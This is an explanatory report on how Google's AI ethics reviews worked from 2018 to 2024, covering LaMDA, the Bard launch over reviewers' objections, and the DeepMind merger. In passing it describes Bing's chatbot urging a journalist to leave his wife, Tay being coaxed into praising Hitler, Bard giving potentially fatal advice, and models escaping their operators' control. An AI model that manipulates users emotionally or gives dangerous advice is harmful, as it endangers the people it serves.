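# Google's AI safety practice from trailing OpenAI to sharing the lead, 2023 to 2025

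## How did Google check its AI products before ChatGPT?

Google, the search and advertising company that Alphabet owns, did much of the research behind modern chatbots, but it was OpenAI, a far smaller company, that brought one to the general public by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Google spent the next two years catching up. By March 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest AI models, but Google released it without a report on its safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking an international promise. Judging whether Google's safety practice slipped while it was catching up, and whether it recovered afterwards, requires knowing what that practice was before ChatGPT.

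Two laboratories did most of Google's AI research in those years. One was Google Brain, the in-house unit, where the engineer Noam Shazeer helped develop the Transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The other was DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014 and that hoped to build artificial general intelligence, or software with the mental range of a human. A much smaller group, the Responsible Innovation team, checked other people's projects against the company's ethical rules. Jen Gennai, who had helped write those rules, set up the team in 2018, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

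### The AI Principles and the review

The rules came out of a dispute over Project Maven, Google's contract with the US Department of Defense to identify and track potential drone targets such as cars. After employees revolted, Google dropped the project and promised to keep its AI out of weapons, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023.

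Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018, in a post that described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google would assess an application against seven objectives, covering social benefit, unfair bias, safety, accountability to people, privacy, scientific quality and likely uses. It also listed four things it would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. (Google rewrote the document in 2025.) Most of this calls for judgement. For instance, somebody had to decide whether the likely benefits would "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks before Google could proceed.

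Google checked its AI products through its AI Principles review, which it outlines in a one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*. When a team submitted a project, reviewers identified the relevant principles, weighed the scale of the possible benefits and harms, consulted specialists in privacy, security or fairness, and used earlier decisions as precedents. They then recommended tests and changes, and decided whether to approve the project. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), reviewers treated risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of *not* launching a product, such as a medical tool for patients who have nothing better. The update adds that most projects were approved as long as the team adopted the reviewers' suggestions.

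In the first year of its AI Principles, Google reviewed a paper by its own researchers on a system that could learn to imitate a new voice from little data. The reviewers worried that people could use it to fake voices and open locks that respond to a spoken password. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), they approved the paper because random recordings from the internet were not good enough to train the system and listeners could still tell the copy from the speaker. But Google decided not to release the code or the models.

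Reviewers could also refuse a project outright. Decisions about new applications that might affect several products went up to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers.

### Who had to ask

Most product teams did not have to go through these reviews. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022) says that a team "can request" a review before a launch. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, cites two employees who called ethics reviews of products "almost entirely voluntary". Google's account and its critics' agree closely, so the claim is fairly safe.

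There were exceptions. Research papers had to pass a review, and so did the customer deals and products of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other businesses. Research on topics such as biometrics, identity or children had to pass a "sensitive topics" review by Gennai's team.

The Cloud committees had the power to block deals, and they used it. In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google for an AI system to judge whom to lend money to, a market that Google Cloud thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewed the deal and voted unanimously against it, because a system that learned from past lending would risk repeating past discrimination. They then barred all deals about creditworthiness until someone had solved that problem. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report, describes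 these decisions and also reports that the Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services for reading emotions from faces.

The review of sensitive research began in June 2020 and required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations departments before they took up subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race. The Star's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), another Reuters report, found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The reporters, Dave and Dastin, quoted an internal page that justified the policy on the grounds that seemingly inoffensive projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". One of the few compulsory checks therefore protected both the public and the company's image, and an outsider cannot easily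 tell which a given intervention served.

Google also scored products for their readiness to launch, in categories such as child safety and fairness (its word for reducing bias). The scores are known from what Gennai told her team in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. She said child safety still had to reach 100 percent, but on fairness a product did not have to get to 99 and "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Insurance Journal does not explain how engineers calculated the percentages, so it is hard to say how much less fairly a product scoring 80 would treat people than one scoring 99. The episode does show that managers set the pass mark and could change it within weeks. They could also overrule the reviewers' findings, as Gennai did in March 2023 with her own team's evaluation of Google's chatbot Bard.

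### Gebru, Mitchell and the pledge of 2021

Google had another ethics group, which people often confuse with Gennai's. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led this team, which studied the harms of AI and published its research. Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google fired her because she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and then complained about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Mitchell left in February 2021. Bloomberg reported that Google pushed both women out.

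That same month Google put its responsible-AI groups under one executive, Marian Croak. In *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, Grant and Bass (2021) described the move as an attempt to stabilize the groups. In May 2021 the company promised to double its AI ethics staff.

More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the two departures were a turning point. One former employee who asked to work on fairness was discouraged so steadily that it affected a performance review. Managers said the fairness work got in the way of "real work". Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher who has since joined the institute Gebru founded, called it "a scary time", since people in her job "were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". Late in 2022, research scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi co-wrote a paper that claimed to prove that very large models cannot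 be both robust and private. Google questioned his use of its name on the paper. He removed the name, and he left the company in February 2023.

These accounts come from a few people, some of whom had reason to be angry. Google's own figures are more favorable. In 2022 it counted more than 200 employees in full-time responsible-AI roles, and it said that consultations with its fairness testers had doubled in a year. But the employees' claim was about influence, which neither figure measures. The 200 were spread across the whole company, so the number does not show whether Google kept its promise to double one group, and the consultation figure does not show how often the advice stopped a launch.

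### Why LaMDA stayed inside

Google had a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project around 2018 under the name Meena, and Google described it in a research paper in 2020. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, then its product manager, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. After Shazeer joined, the team gave Meena more data and computing power, and it became LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to open LaMDA to outside researchers, build it into the company's voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. At its annual conference in May 2021, Google showed two recorded conversations with LaMDA, including one in which it played the dwarf planet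 Pluto. De Freitas and Shazeer resigned late that year and founded their own chatbot company.

On one account, Google was cautious on principle. Early in November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not yet be responsible to let people produce AI text and images in bulk without controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). The timing makes this account more credible, because Ghahramani did not yet have to explain why Google had fallen behind. By the end of 2022, LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews as part of a slow opening to a few outside users. Google also withheld its image generator, Imagen, after finding that it favoured lighter skin and drew people in various professions to fit Western gender stereotypes, even though competing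 image generators were already in use.

The rival account is that Google was protecting its reputation and its search business. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives feared a public demonstration could damage both. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and wrong answers would hurt a search engine more than a start-up's experiment. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade, interviewed by Kantrowitz, attributed the delay to worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had coaxed into praising Hitler in 2016. His interview supports both accounts, because management gave safety and fairness as its reasons, but he thought it feared embarrassment.

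Google's leaders have since come close to agreeing with him. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that Brin, the co-founder, said in December 2025 that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". He also said that "we for sure messed up" by investing too little after Google published the Transformer paper, according to the transcript of the talk, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025). Pichai said in October 2025 that the chatbot still had many faults at the time and that people would not have accepted it from Google, though he thought a launch had perhaps been only months away, NDTV reported. Nemade doubts that, and is convinced Google would have held the technology back if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

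Before November 2022 the two accounts predict nearly the same behaviour, since a chatbot that insults people or invents facts is bad for both users and Google. The credit-scoring refusal is the best evidence for principle, because Google gave up money it wanted. For LaMDA, the better test was what Google would do once caution began to weaken its position. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that if ChatGPT ever became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". Bard, which Google opened to the public in March 2023, ran on LaMDA's technology. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. That explanation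 fits the second account better, at least on what tipped the decision.

### Model cards

Google's ethics research produced the model card, which outlasted its creators' time at the company. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model to state its purpose, limits and test results. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they formally presented in 2019. They wanted buyers, regulators and other developers to be able to compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, so they asked for test results broken down by group. For example, a face detector that works well on average may still fail on people with darker skin.

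*“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists the nine headings of the original template. Two cover basic facts about the model and its intended uses. Five cover performance: the groups and conditions across which it may vary, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data, and the results. The last two cover ethical questions and any remaining warnings or advice. Google made the cards part of its own review process, in which reviewers regularly told teams to publish one. The company compared the cards to nutrition labels, which is slightly generous, because food companies must by law print a label and Google had not bound itself to publish cards. None of the nine headings covers tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a question that few models in 2018 were capable enough to raise.

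### Two meanings of "safety"

The missing heading points to an ambiguity in the word "safety" that runs through the whole dispute over Google. It can mean protection from everyday harms, such as a chatbot stating falsehoods, repeating prejudices or giving harmful medical advice. In an early case from 2015, Google Photos applied the label "gorillas" to pictures that showed a Black software developer with a friend. Google said in 2018 that its solution had been to remove the search term, not to repair the technology. "Safety" can also mean protection from severe dangers, such as a model that helps a user make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or that escapes its operators' control.

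A developer may do well at one and badly at the other, and different people tend to complain about each. The ethics staff who spoke to Bloomberg cared about the first, while the parliamentarians of 2025 invoked a promise about the second. Bloomberg also reported that when Google's managers discussed ethics in public, they tended to talk about hypothetical machines beyond human control rather than products that could already do harm. Some in the field have criticized this as a form of marketing.

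Before ChatGPT, Google's checks dealt mainly with everyday harms. The 2018 ban on weapons covers only what Google sets out to build. The later fear was that strangers would use a general-purpose model for purposes Google never intended. The seventh principle, on limiting abusive uses, is closer to that concern, and reviewers applied it in the voice-imitation case. Google did not publish rules for testing its strongest models for severe dangers until 2024.

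## Were Google's reviewers overruled before Bard was released?

The New York Times reported that two members of Gennai's team recommended in March 2023 that Google hold back Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. Google opened Bard to the public that month. In the reply the newspaper printed, Gennai did not deny that her reviewers had objected. Her critics say she overruled them, while she says she added to their list of risks and passed the matter up to more senior people. Both descriptions may be accurate, and much depends on what those senior people got to read.

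### The code red and the hundred days

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times, which had obtained internal memos and audio, reported that Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups to respond to ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* adds that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was reassigning staff to build and release AI products, aiming for a conference expected in May.

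In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast interview recorded nine days after Bard opened, Pichai said, "I did not issue a code red", though he allowed that other people had probably sent emails announcing one. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), an article on the same interview, attributed the code red to "someone in management". Who announced it matters little, because Pichai said in the same answer that he was asking teams to move with urgency, which is what the phrase meant in practice. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, understood that many employees' bonuses and promotions now depended on meeting a goal related to AI.

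Google gave a team under Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Quartz cites the deadline from a Wired history, for which Wired interviewed Hsiao and more than 50 other current and former employees. Hsiao said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", which does not specify which should take priority if the two conflicted. Bard opened 111 days after ChatGPT.

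A presentation that the New York Times saw that winter described a fast-track procedure, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Product teams would find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in a release. When the Hard Fork hosts asked whether safety checks still applied, Pichai said that big companies create bottlenecks, that Google was only trying to be efficient, and that its commitment to safety was "unwavering". His answer is a fair defense of faster reviews but does little to justify the recalibration, because a company can clear a bottleneck without changing how much risk it will take.

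Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, delivered the same message in person to research and safety executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, the panel that ruled on the hardest cases. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard for a release and that they should fast-track AI projects. Gennai, who was there, described the meeting to her staff. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, she quoted Walker as saying "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. This account comes from *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times investigation, for which the newspaper interviewed 15 current and former Google and Microsoft employees.

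When Gennai told her team in December that "80, 85 percent" might be enough on fairness scores, she was relaying a priority that came from above her and talking about launches in general. Her remark shows that Google was prepared to lower a pass mark. Bloomberg, which reported the remark, did not say how Bard scored on fairness, so it is unclear whether Bard needed the lower mark.

In January 2023 Google and its parent cut about 12,000 jobs. The responsible-AI team lost at least three people, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal. They were a small share of Google's responsible-AI staff, but they included the head of governance and programs, who left about two months before the reviewers had to judge Bard.

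Being in second place cannot fully explain why Google loosened its rules, because Microsoft behaved much the same way that winter while it was ahead. Microsoft's ethicists had warned about a planned chatbot ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard, but the company still added the chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March, Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. In the middle of that month, Microsoft laid off the rest of one of its largest technology ethics teams, though it said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

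### From the advertisement to the opening

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. On February 8 Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8 percent, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before, so the error probably does not explain all of the fall. Hsiao later called it "an innocent mistake", Quartz reports. The error did the public no harm, but it showed Google's managers how expensive a wrong answer could be. One might expect that to have helped anyone asking for more time.

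A Google employee who worked on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its project timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly". Another employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, though critics sometimes cite them as if they had all signed it. Many of them agreed that Bard's answers contradicted each other or were badly wrong on simple factual questions. The complaint was as much about quality as about danger.

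*Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that at the start of March, the head of Bard assured employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". It matters less that a chatbot makes things up if people use it to get ideas for a party, but Google could not choose what people would ask. Pichai conceded this on Hard Fork at the end of the month, saying that Google had tried to steer users toward creative and collaborative requests, "but people do a variety of things".

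Shortly before Bard's release, Google asked its employees to try it. Bloomberg saw screenshots of the discussion that followed, in which one employee called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One employee had asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would end in a crash. Another reported answers about scuba diving "which would likely result in serious injury or death". The scuba answers are more worrying because a new diver might well look something up before a dive, while hardly anyone will consult a chatbot in the cockpit. The quoted comments don't show how often an ordinary user would have met such answers.

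On March 21 Google released Bard to some users. In its launch post, Google (2023) said that Bard ran on a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and acknowledged that language models are "not without their faults". According to a later Google overview, responses had to pass technical filters, those that passed were ranked by quality, and trained people examined flagged responses. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) lists other safeguards, including a cap on exchanges per conversation, a "Google it" button for checking facts, and limits on Bard's claims to be human.

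By then, Gennai's team had documented three concerns about chatbots: they could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable "tech-facilitated violence" through mass online harassment. Google's safeguards match these concerns fairly well. The button addresses false information, the limits on human-sounding talk address emotional attachment, and the filters address harassment. But the button, which relies on users to suspect an answer and check it, is considerably weaker than the filters, which stop an answer from reaching users. The plane and scuba answers were false information, so they fell under the weaker safeguard.

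Pichai has since said that Google held its chatbot back before ChatGPT for safety reasons. In April 2026 he told the podcast host John Collison that systems such as LaMDA existed inside the company but were not reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). But Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. If LaMDA was too unreliable in November 2022, either the safeguards had fixed the problem by the following March or Google had become willing to accept it. The two reviewers evidently did not think the safeguards had fixed it.

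### Two accounts of one evaluation

The New York Times published the first and fuller account in early April 2023. Two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in March that recommended blocking the release. They believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready, even with its safeguards. Gennai then changed their document. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

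About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Gennai had overruled "members of her team" who had found Bard not ready because it could cause harm. It did not specify how many reviewers objected or mention her removing a recommendation or softening the text. The two accounts are compatible, but the most serious allegation, that she altered the reviewers' findings to make Bard look safer, appears only in the earlier one.

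The two reports are also not clearly independent. Both rely on unnamed people close to the review. There cannot have been many such people, and the same ones may have talked to both sets of reporters. Business Insider also ran the story, but it was summarizing the New York Times.

Gennai's replies establish more about what happened than the anonymous sources do. She told the New York Times that her reviewers had no say in whether Bard went ahead because it was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone. After the team's evaluation, she said, she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and "escalated the resulting analysis" to senior people in product, research and business. She said they "determined it was appropriate to move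 forward" with a limited experimental launch, on condition of continued training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

Gennai concedes that she changed the reviewers' analysis, and her complaint that they should not have weighed in on the launch implies that they did. The dispute is over how she changed the analysis. Her critics say she made the risks look smaller, and she says she added more of them. She could have done both, because Google's reviewers treated risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Adding risks to the list could still leave a lower total if she reduced the ratings of those already on it. Comparing the two versions would settle the question, but Google has not published either.

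### The former employee who spoke to Fox

A third account appeared in 2024, after Google had renamed Bard as Gemini and run into trouble with its image generator. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former high-level employee said that the chatbot's expert reviewers had called it unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses and pushed the product up to the leadership. Gennai argued that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not usually go through those review steps, a defense the source dismissed with an obscenity.

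The same person said that some employees had wanted to examine Bard's training data and its embeddings (the numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of words) because early results were "concerning". Managers refused, the person said, because Google was losing to ChatGPT. The source also claimed that the company no longer cared about fairness, bias or ethics as long as the product did not generate child sexual abuse material or embarrass Google over a politician.

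A Google spokesperson replied that these were "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view" and misrepresented how the company launches AI products. It is reasonable to point out that the claims are old and come from one person. The former employee spoke anonymously about a year after the event, and a newspaper had already published the same version of the editing, possibly with this person as one of its sources. The Fox article therefore adds no support for the allegation about the document. The claim that Google had given up on fairness also goes further than the other evidence, since Gennai had reportedly proposed lowering the pass mark for fairness rather than removing it.

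The source is more useful on how reviews worked, partly because some of its account matches what Google has published. Reviewers could ask product teams to run tests, but the teams could refuse, which fits the largely voluntary system Google described. Requests for review came through an online form in a system with the acronym CHAOS, with no alerts and no deadline unless somebody mentioned a launch. Managers had no consistent method for assigning cases, and many of those who completed reviews had no technical background.

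The source criticized Google by saying that reviewers often did not understand the systems they reviewed, but this also supports Gennai. It makes it more plausible that the evaluation of Bard contained "inaccurate assumptions" and that a director was right to correct them. Reviewers who did not understand Bard should not have had the final say on it, but there is no evidence either way about whether the two who wrote the evaluation understood it.

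### Overruled or escalated?

If senior leaders really made the decision, Gennai can fairly say that she escalated the question rather than overruled the reviewers, since she left it to someone else to decide. But if the New York Times's sources are right that she deleted the recommendation first, the leaders would have read a list of Bard's risks without learning that the people who compiled it thought Google should wait. They could still have refused to release Bard, but they would have lacked the best reason for doing so. In that case the escalation had the same effect as overruling the reviewers, whoever made the final decision.

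If the leaders knew about the objection, from the document or from conversation, then they overruled the reviewers themselves and Gennai's part was smaller. In both versions someone senior set the recommendation aside, so the reviewers were overruled, although it is less certain who did it.

Managers often reject their specialists' advice, sometimes correctly, so overruling the reviewers would not in itself be a scandal. If managers could never reject a review's advice, the review would be a veto. Concealment would make this case worse than ordinary, but that claim rests on the accounts of two unnamed people.

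Gennai's answer is that, under the procedure, reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against an experiment. This is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier practice. Google had conducted AI Principles reviews even for LaMDA's limited release to outside users, which was clearly an experiment. In Google's one-page summary of the process, reviewers also decide whether to approve a project, with no exception for previews. But reviews of most products were close to voluntary, so Google may never have had a firm rule for Gennai to break. She may have been describing the procedure as she understood it, or one that she and her superiors had adopted that winter. The Green Lane presentation makes the latter quite possible.

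She said a group of leaders from product, research and business made the decision. She did not mention anyone whose job was safety or ethics, though her description may have been incomplete. She also did not say whether this group was the council that Walker had told to get in line.

### The word "experiment"

According to employees who spoke to Bloomberg, Google's leaders decided in December 2022 that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments". By March, the label also limited what Google's reviewers could recommend. Gennai told the New York Times in an email that because Bard was an experiment, her reviewers could not advise against releasing it.

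Google's more flattering explanation was that it had released Bard as a limited experiment *because of* its internal debates about the risks. If so, the objectors got part of what they wanted, a smaller launch instead of a block. Google may have meant its long-running debates over chatbots in general, in which case the explanation could well be right. But it does not fit the March evaluation. Gennai's defense requires that Bard was already an experiment when the reviewers wrote, so their objection could not have made it one. And if Bloomberg's sources are right about December, the leaders had chosen the label about three months before the reviewers objected.

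On the podcast Hard Fork, Pichai made a respectable argument for releasing a product this way. He said a developer cannot foresee everything people will ask, so it releases a weak model and bases its safeguards on what it learns. He compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, and said Google had deliberately held back its stronger models until it could be sure of handling them. This is a real form of caution, and it put Google at a disadvantage, because reviewers found Bard dull beside ChatGPT. But in the same conversation, nine days after Bard opened, Pichai announced that it would move to a more capable model called PaLM "pretty soon", perhaps by the time the podcast appeared, which left Google little time to learn from the weaker model.

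Google seems to have been unsure when the experiment ended. The Google progress report for 2023 refers to "Bard's initial launch in May" in one place and says in another that Bard launched "in early 2023". The May date may be a slip, or it may mean that Google did not consider the March release a launch, which is roughly what Gennai had argued. The public was already using Bard in April, and users would have found it hard to see the distinction. Two years later, Google applied the "experimental" label to a far stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

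### The staff who thought the checks were enough

Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks on its new AI products and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. They were unnamed, like the critics, and deserve the same weight, although they get one sentence in the article and the critics get most of the rest. Others at Google believed that new technology should reach the public as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster.

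Much of the bureaucracy that the code red removed had protected nobody. Nemade, the former product manager for Google's early chatbot, saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Another former employee said that before it, Google's engineers could hardly get access to the company's most advanced models and tried ideas on other companies' models first.

Google's figures partly support the optimists. It did more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and says that it reviewed all its generative AI projects. Bard's review was among the 500, according to OODA Loop, which quotes a Wired article. Google wrote in *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* in mid-2023 that it had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early-stage projects. That would be a real improvement on the earlier system, in which many products could skip a review. But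 the total has limited value, because Bard's review counts the same as it would have if Google had followed the recommendation.

The progress report also says that Google releases generative AI products to the public only after they have incorporated the "recommended or conditional mitigations". A mitigation is a change that makes a product safer, such as an extra filter. Advice not to launch is not a mitigation, so Google could keep this promise and still release a product its reviewers wanted to stop.

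The ethics staff told Bloomberg that managers had instructed them not to get in the way of the generative AI tools in development or try to kill any of them. They said it had become futile to speak up. Several employees believed that new guidelines for internal mailing lists, which Google presented as a way to reduce toxicity, were really meant to police what people said. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI Principles. He did not address the alleged instruction in the comments Bloomberg printed. The allegation rests on unnamed employees, with no supporting document, but it is consistent with what Gennai said Walker had told the council.

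### Did the feared harm follow?

Neither the New York Times nor Bloomberg identified anyone injured by Bard's advice, though both wrote within a month of its release. An Associated Press reporter who had a long conversation with Bard, in an article that Fortune (2023) carried in late March, found it tamer than Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Bard showed none of Bing's disturbing behavior, which had included comparing another AP reporter to Hitler and urging a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Google's limits on human-sounding talk may have worked against emotional manipulation, at least, but one reporter's conversation is thin evidence.

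The milder harm, false information, did occur, as Google had said in its launch post that it would. In April, Pichai himself was drawing attention to Bard's defects, according to the headline of *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce, 2023). Nobody knows how much damage the errors did, because people who act on a bad answer about medicine or money rarely report it to the company that supplied it, and may never find out that the answer was wrong. Bard's small audience and dull reputation also limited the damage, though Google can take credit only for the small audience.

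Still, the leaders who approved the launch could not know how it would turn out. According to Google's own testers, Bard had recently given potentially fatal advice, and the leaders had a plan to add training, guardrails and disclaimers. The decision was defensible if that work had dealt with the dangerous answers by March 21. Gennai said the work made Bard safer, but she did not say in either of her published replies whether anyone had asked Bard about scuba diving again.

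## What did merging Google Brain and DeepMind change about who decided on safety?

Google merged its two AI laboratories on April 20, 2023, a month after it opened Bard. The new unit, Google DeepMind, took over building Google's strongest models, but the product reviewers and responsible-AI researchers stayed in other divisions. A year later Google moved the researchers into Google DeepMind. Executives made the launch decisions throughout.

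### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind had spent years trying to loosen Google's control. Its founders sought, among other things, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. That reasoning comes from people familiar with the plans, whom the Wall Street Journal interviewed for an article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). DeepMind's leaders also proposed a partial spin-out from Google, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

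The talks ended in April 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. DeepMind already had an ethics board but declined to say who sat on it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one was weaker.

DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014, so the merger did not end its freedom as an independent laboratory. Two years before the merger, Google's executives had already secured most of the seats on the board that was to judge DeepMind's work. In 2023 DeepMind still operated at a distance from the rest of Google, with its own managers in London and a research program that was not centered on a product.

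It is also unclear whether independence would have made DeepMind more careful. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent when it released ChatGPT. A nonprofit structure would have changed who could overrule DeepMind's leaders, but those leaders might still have wanted to move fast.

### What the merger moved

Google Brain brought the Transformer to the new unit, along with TensorFlow, a widely used software toolkit for building AI. DeepMind was known for AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

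Google gave both safety and speed as reasons for the merger. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" and that pooling talent and computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The case for speed is easy to follow, since Google no longer had to divide its people and machines between two laboratories. Neither explained how the merger would make the systems safer.

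In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that building general AI safely meant solving very hard scientific and engineering problems, and that this required "greater speed" and simpler decisions. Simpler decisions usually give fewer people a chance to object. There is a defensible argument that a careful developer needs to be near the front because a laboratory that falls behind has little influence on how others treat risk, but Hassabis did not make it in his note.

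Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the division that had housed Brain, and reported to Pichai. Dean's first project was a series of powerful models that could handle more than text, which Google later named Gemini. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice president of product. A new Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, would oversee the unit's research progress and direction.

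Pichai left responsible-AI research in Google Research, under James Manyika. Gennai's Responsible Innovation team was even further from the merged unit, in the compliance and integrity office of global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. DeepMind brought its own safety researchers into the merged unit, but the people who had reviewed Bard gained no authority over the models that would replace it.

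### The end of the Responsible Innovation team

In January 2024 Google split up Gennai's team, which had about 30 members according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024). Google moved 90 percent of them to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of its services, and left the rest, about three people, where they were. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Gennai left her role the same month, and her LinkedIn profile then listed her as an adviser on AI ethics and compliance.

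Pichai had just put responsible AI at the top of the company's priorities for 2024. A Google spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, OODA Loop reported. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the change made employees question whether Google could keep its promise.

The move to trust and safety kept the reviewers in the global affairs division, no closer to the engineers. Workload was a practical argument for the move. The team's 500-odd reviews in 2023 came to about 17 per member, or one every three weeks, and a department that was already testing products for abuse could plausibly have helped.

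Google gave up a single group, with a known head, whose whole job was to apply the AI Principles. If a product went wrong in 2022, it was fairly clear whom to ask about the ethics review. After January 2024, that depended on which part of which department had handled the review. But the old arrangement had not delayed Bard, so it is hard to argue that Google removed a strong safeguard.

### Moving the researchers to the models

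The more important change came in April 2024, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He confirmed that Google had moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was spending more on AI testing. Google was also standardizing launch requirements for AI features and expanding its red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

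These measures are sensible because researchers who study a model during training can ask for different data or a different method, but by a week before launch they can ask for little more than a filter. Pichai also wrote that the moves would create clearer accountability "at every level". But he presented the whole reorganization as a way to "improve velocity and execution". The safety researchers were joining Google DeepMind, the part of Google with the most urgent deadlines, and in the same memo he moved all of the company's model building there to give product teams one place to go for a model.

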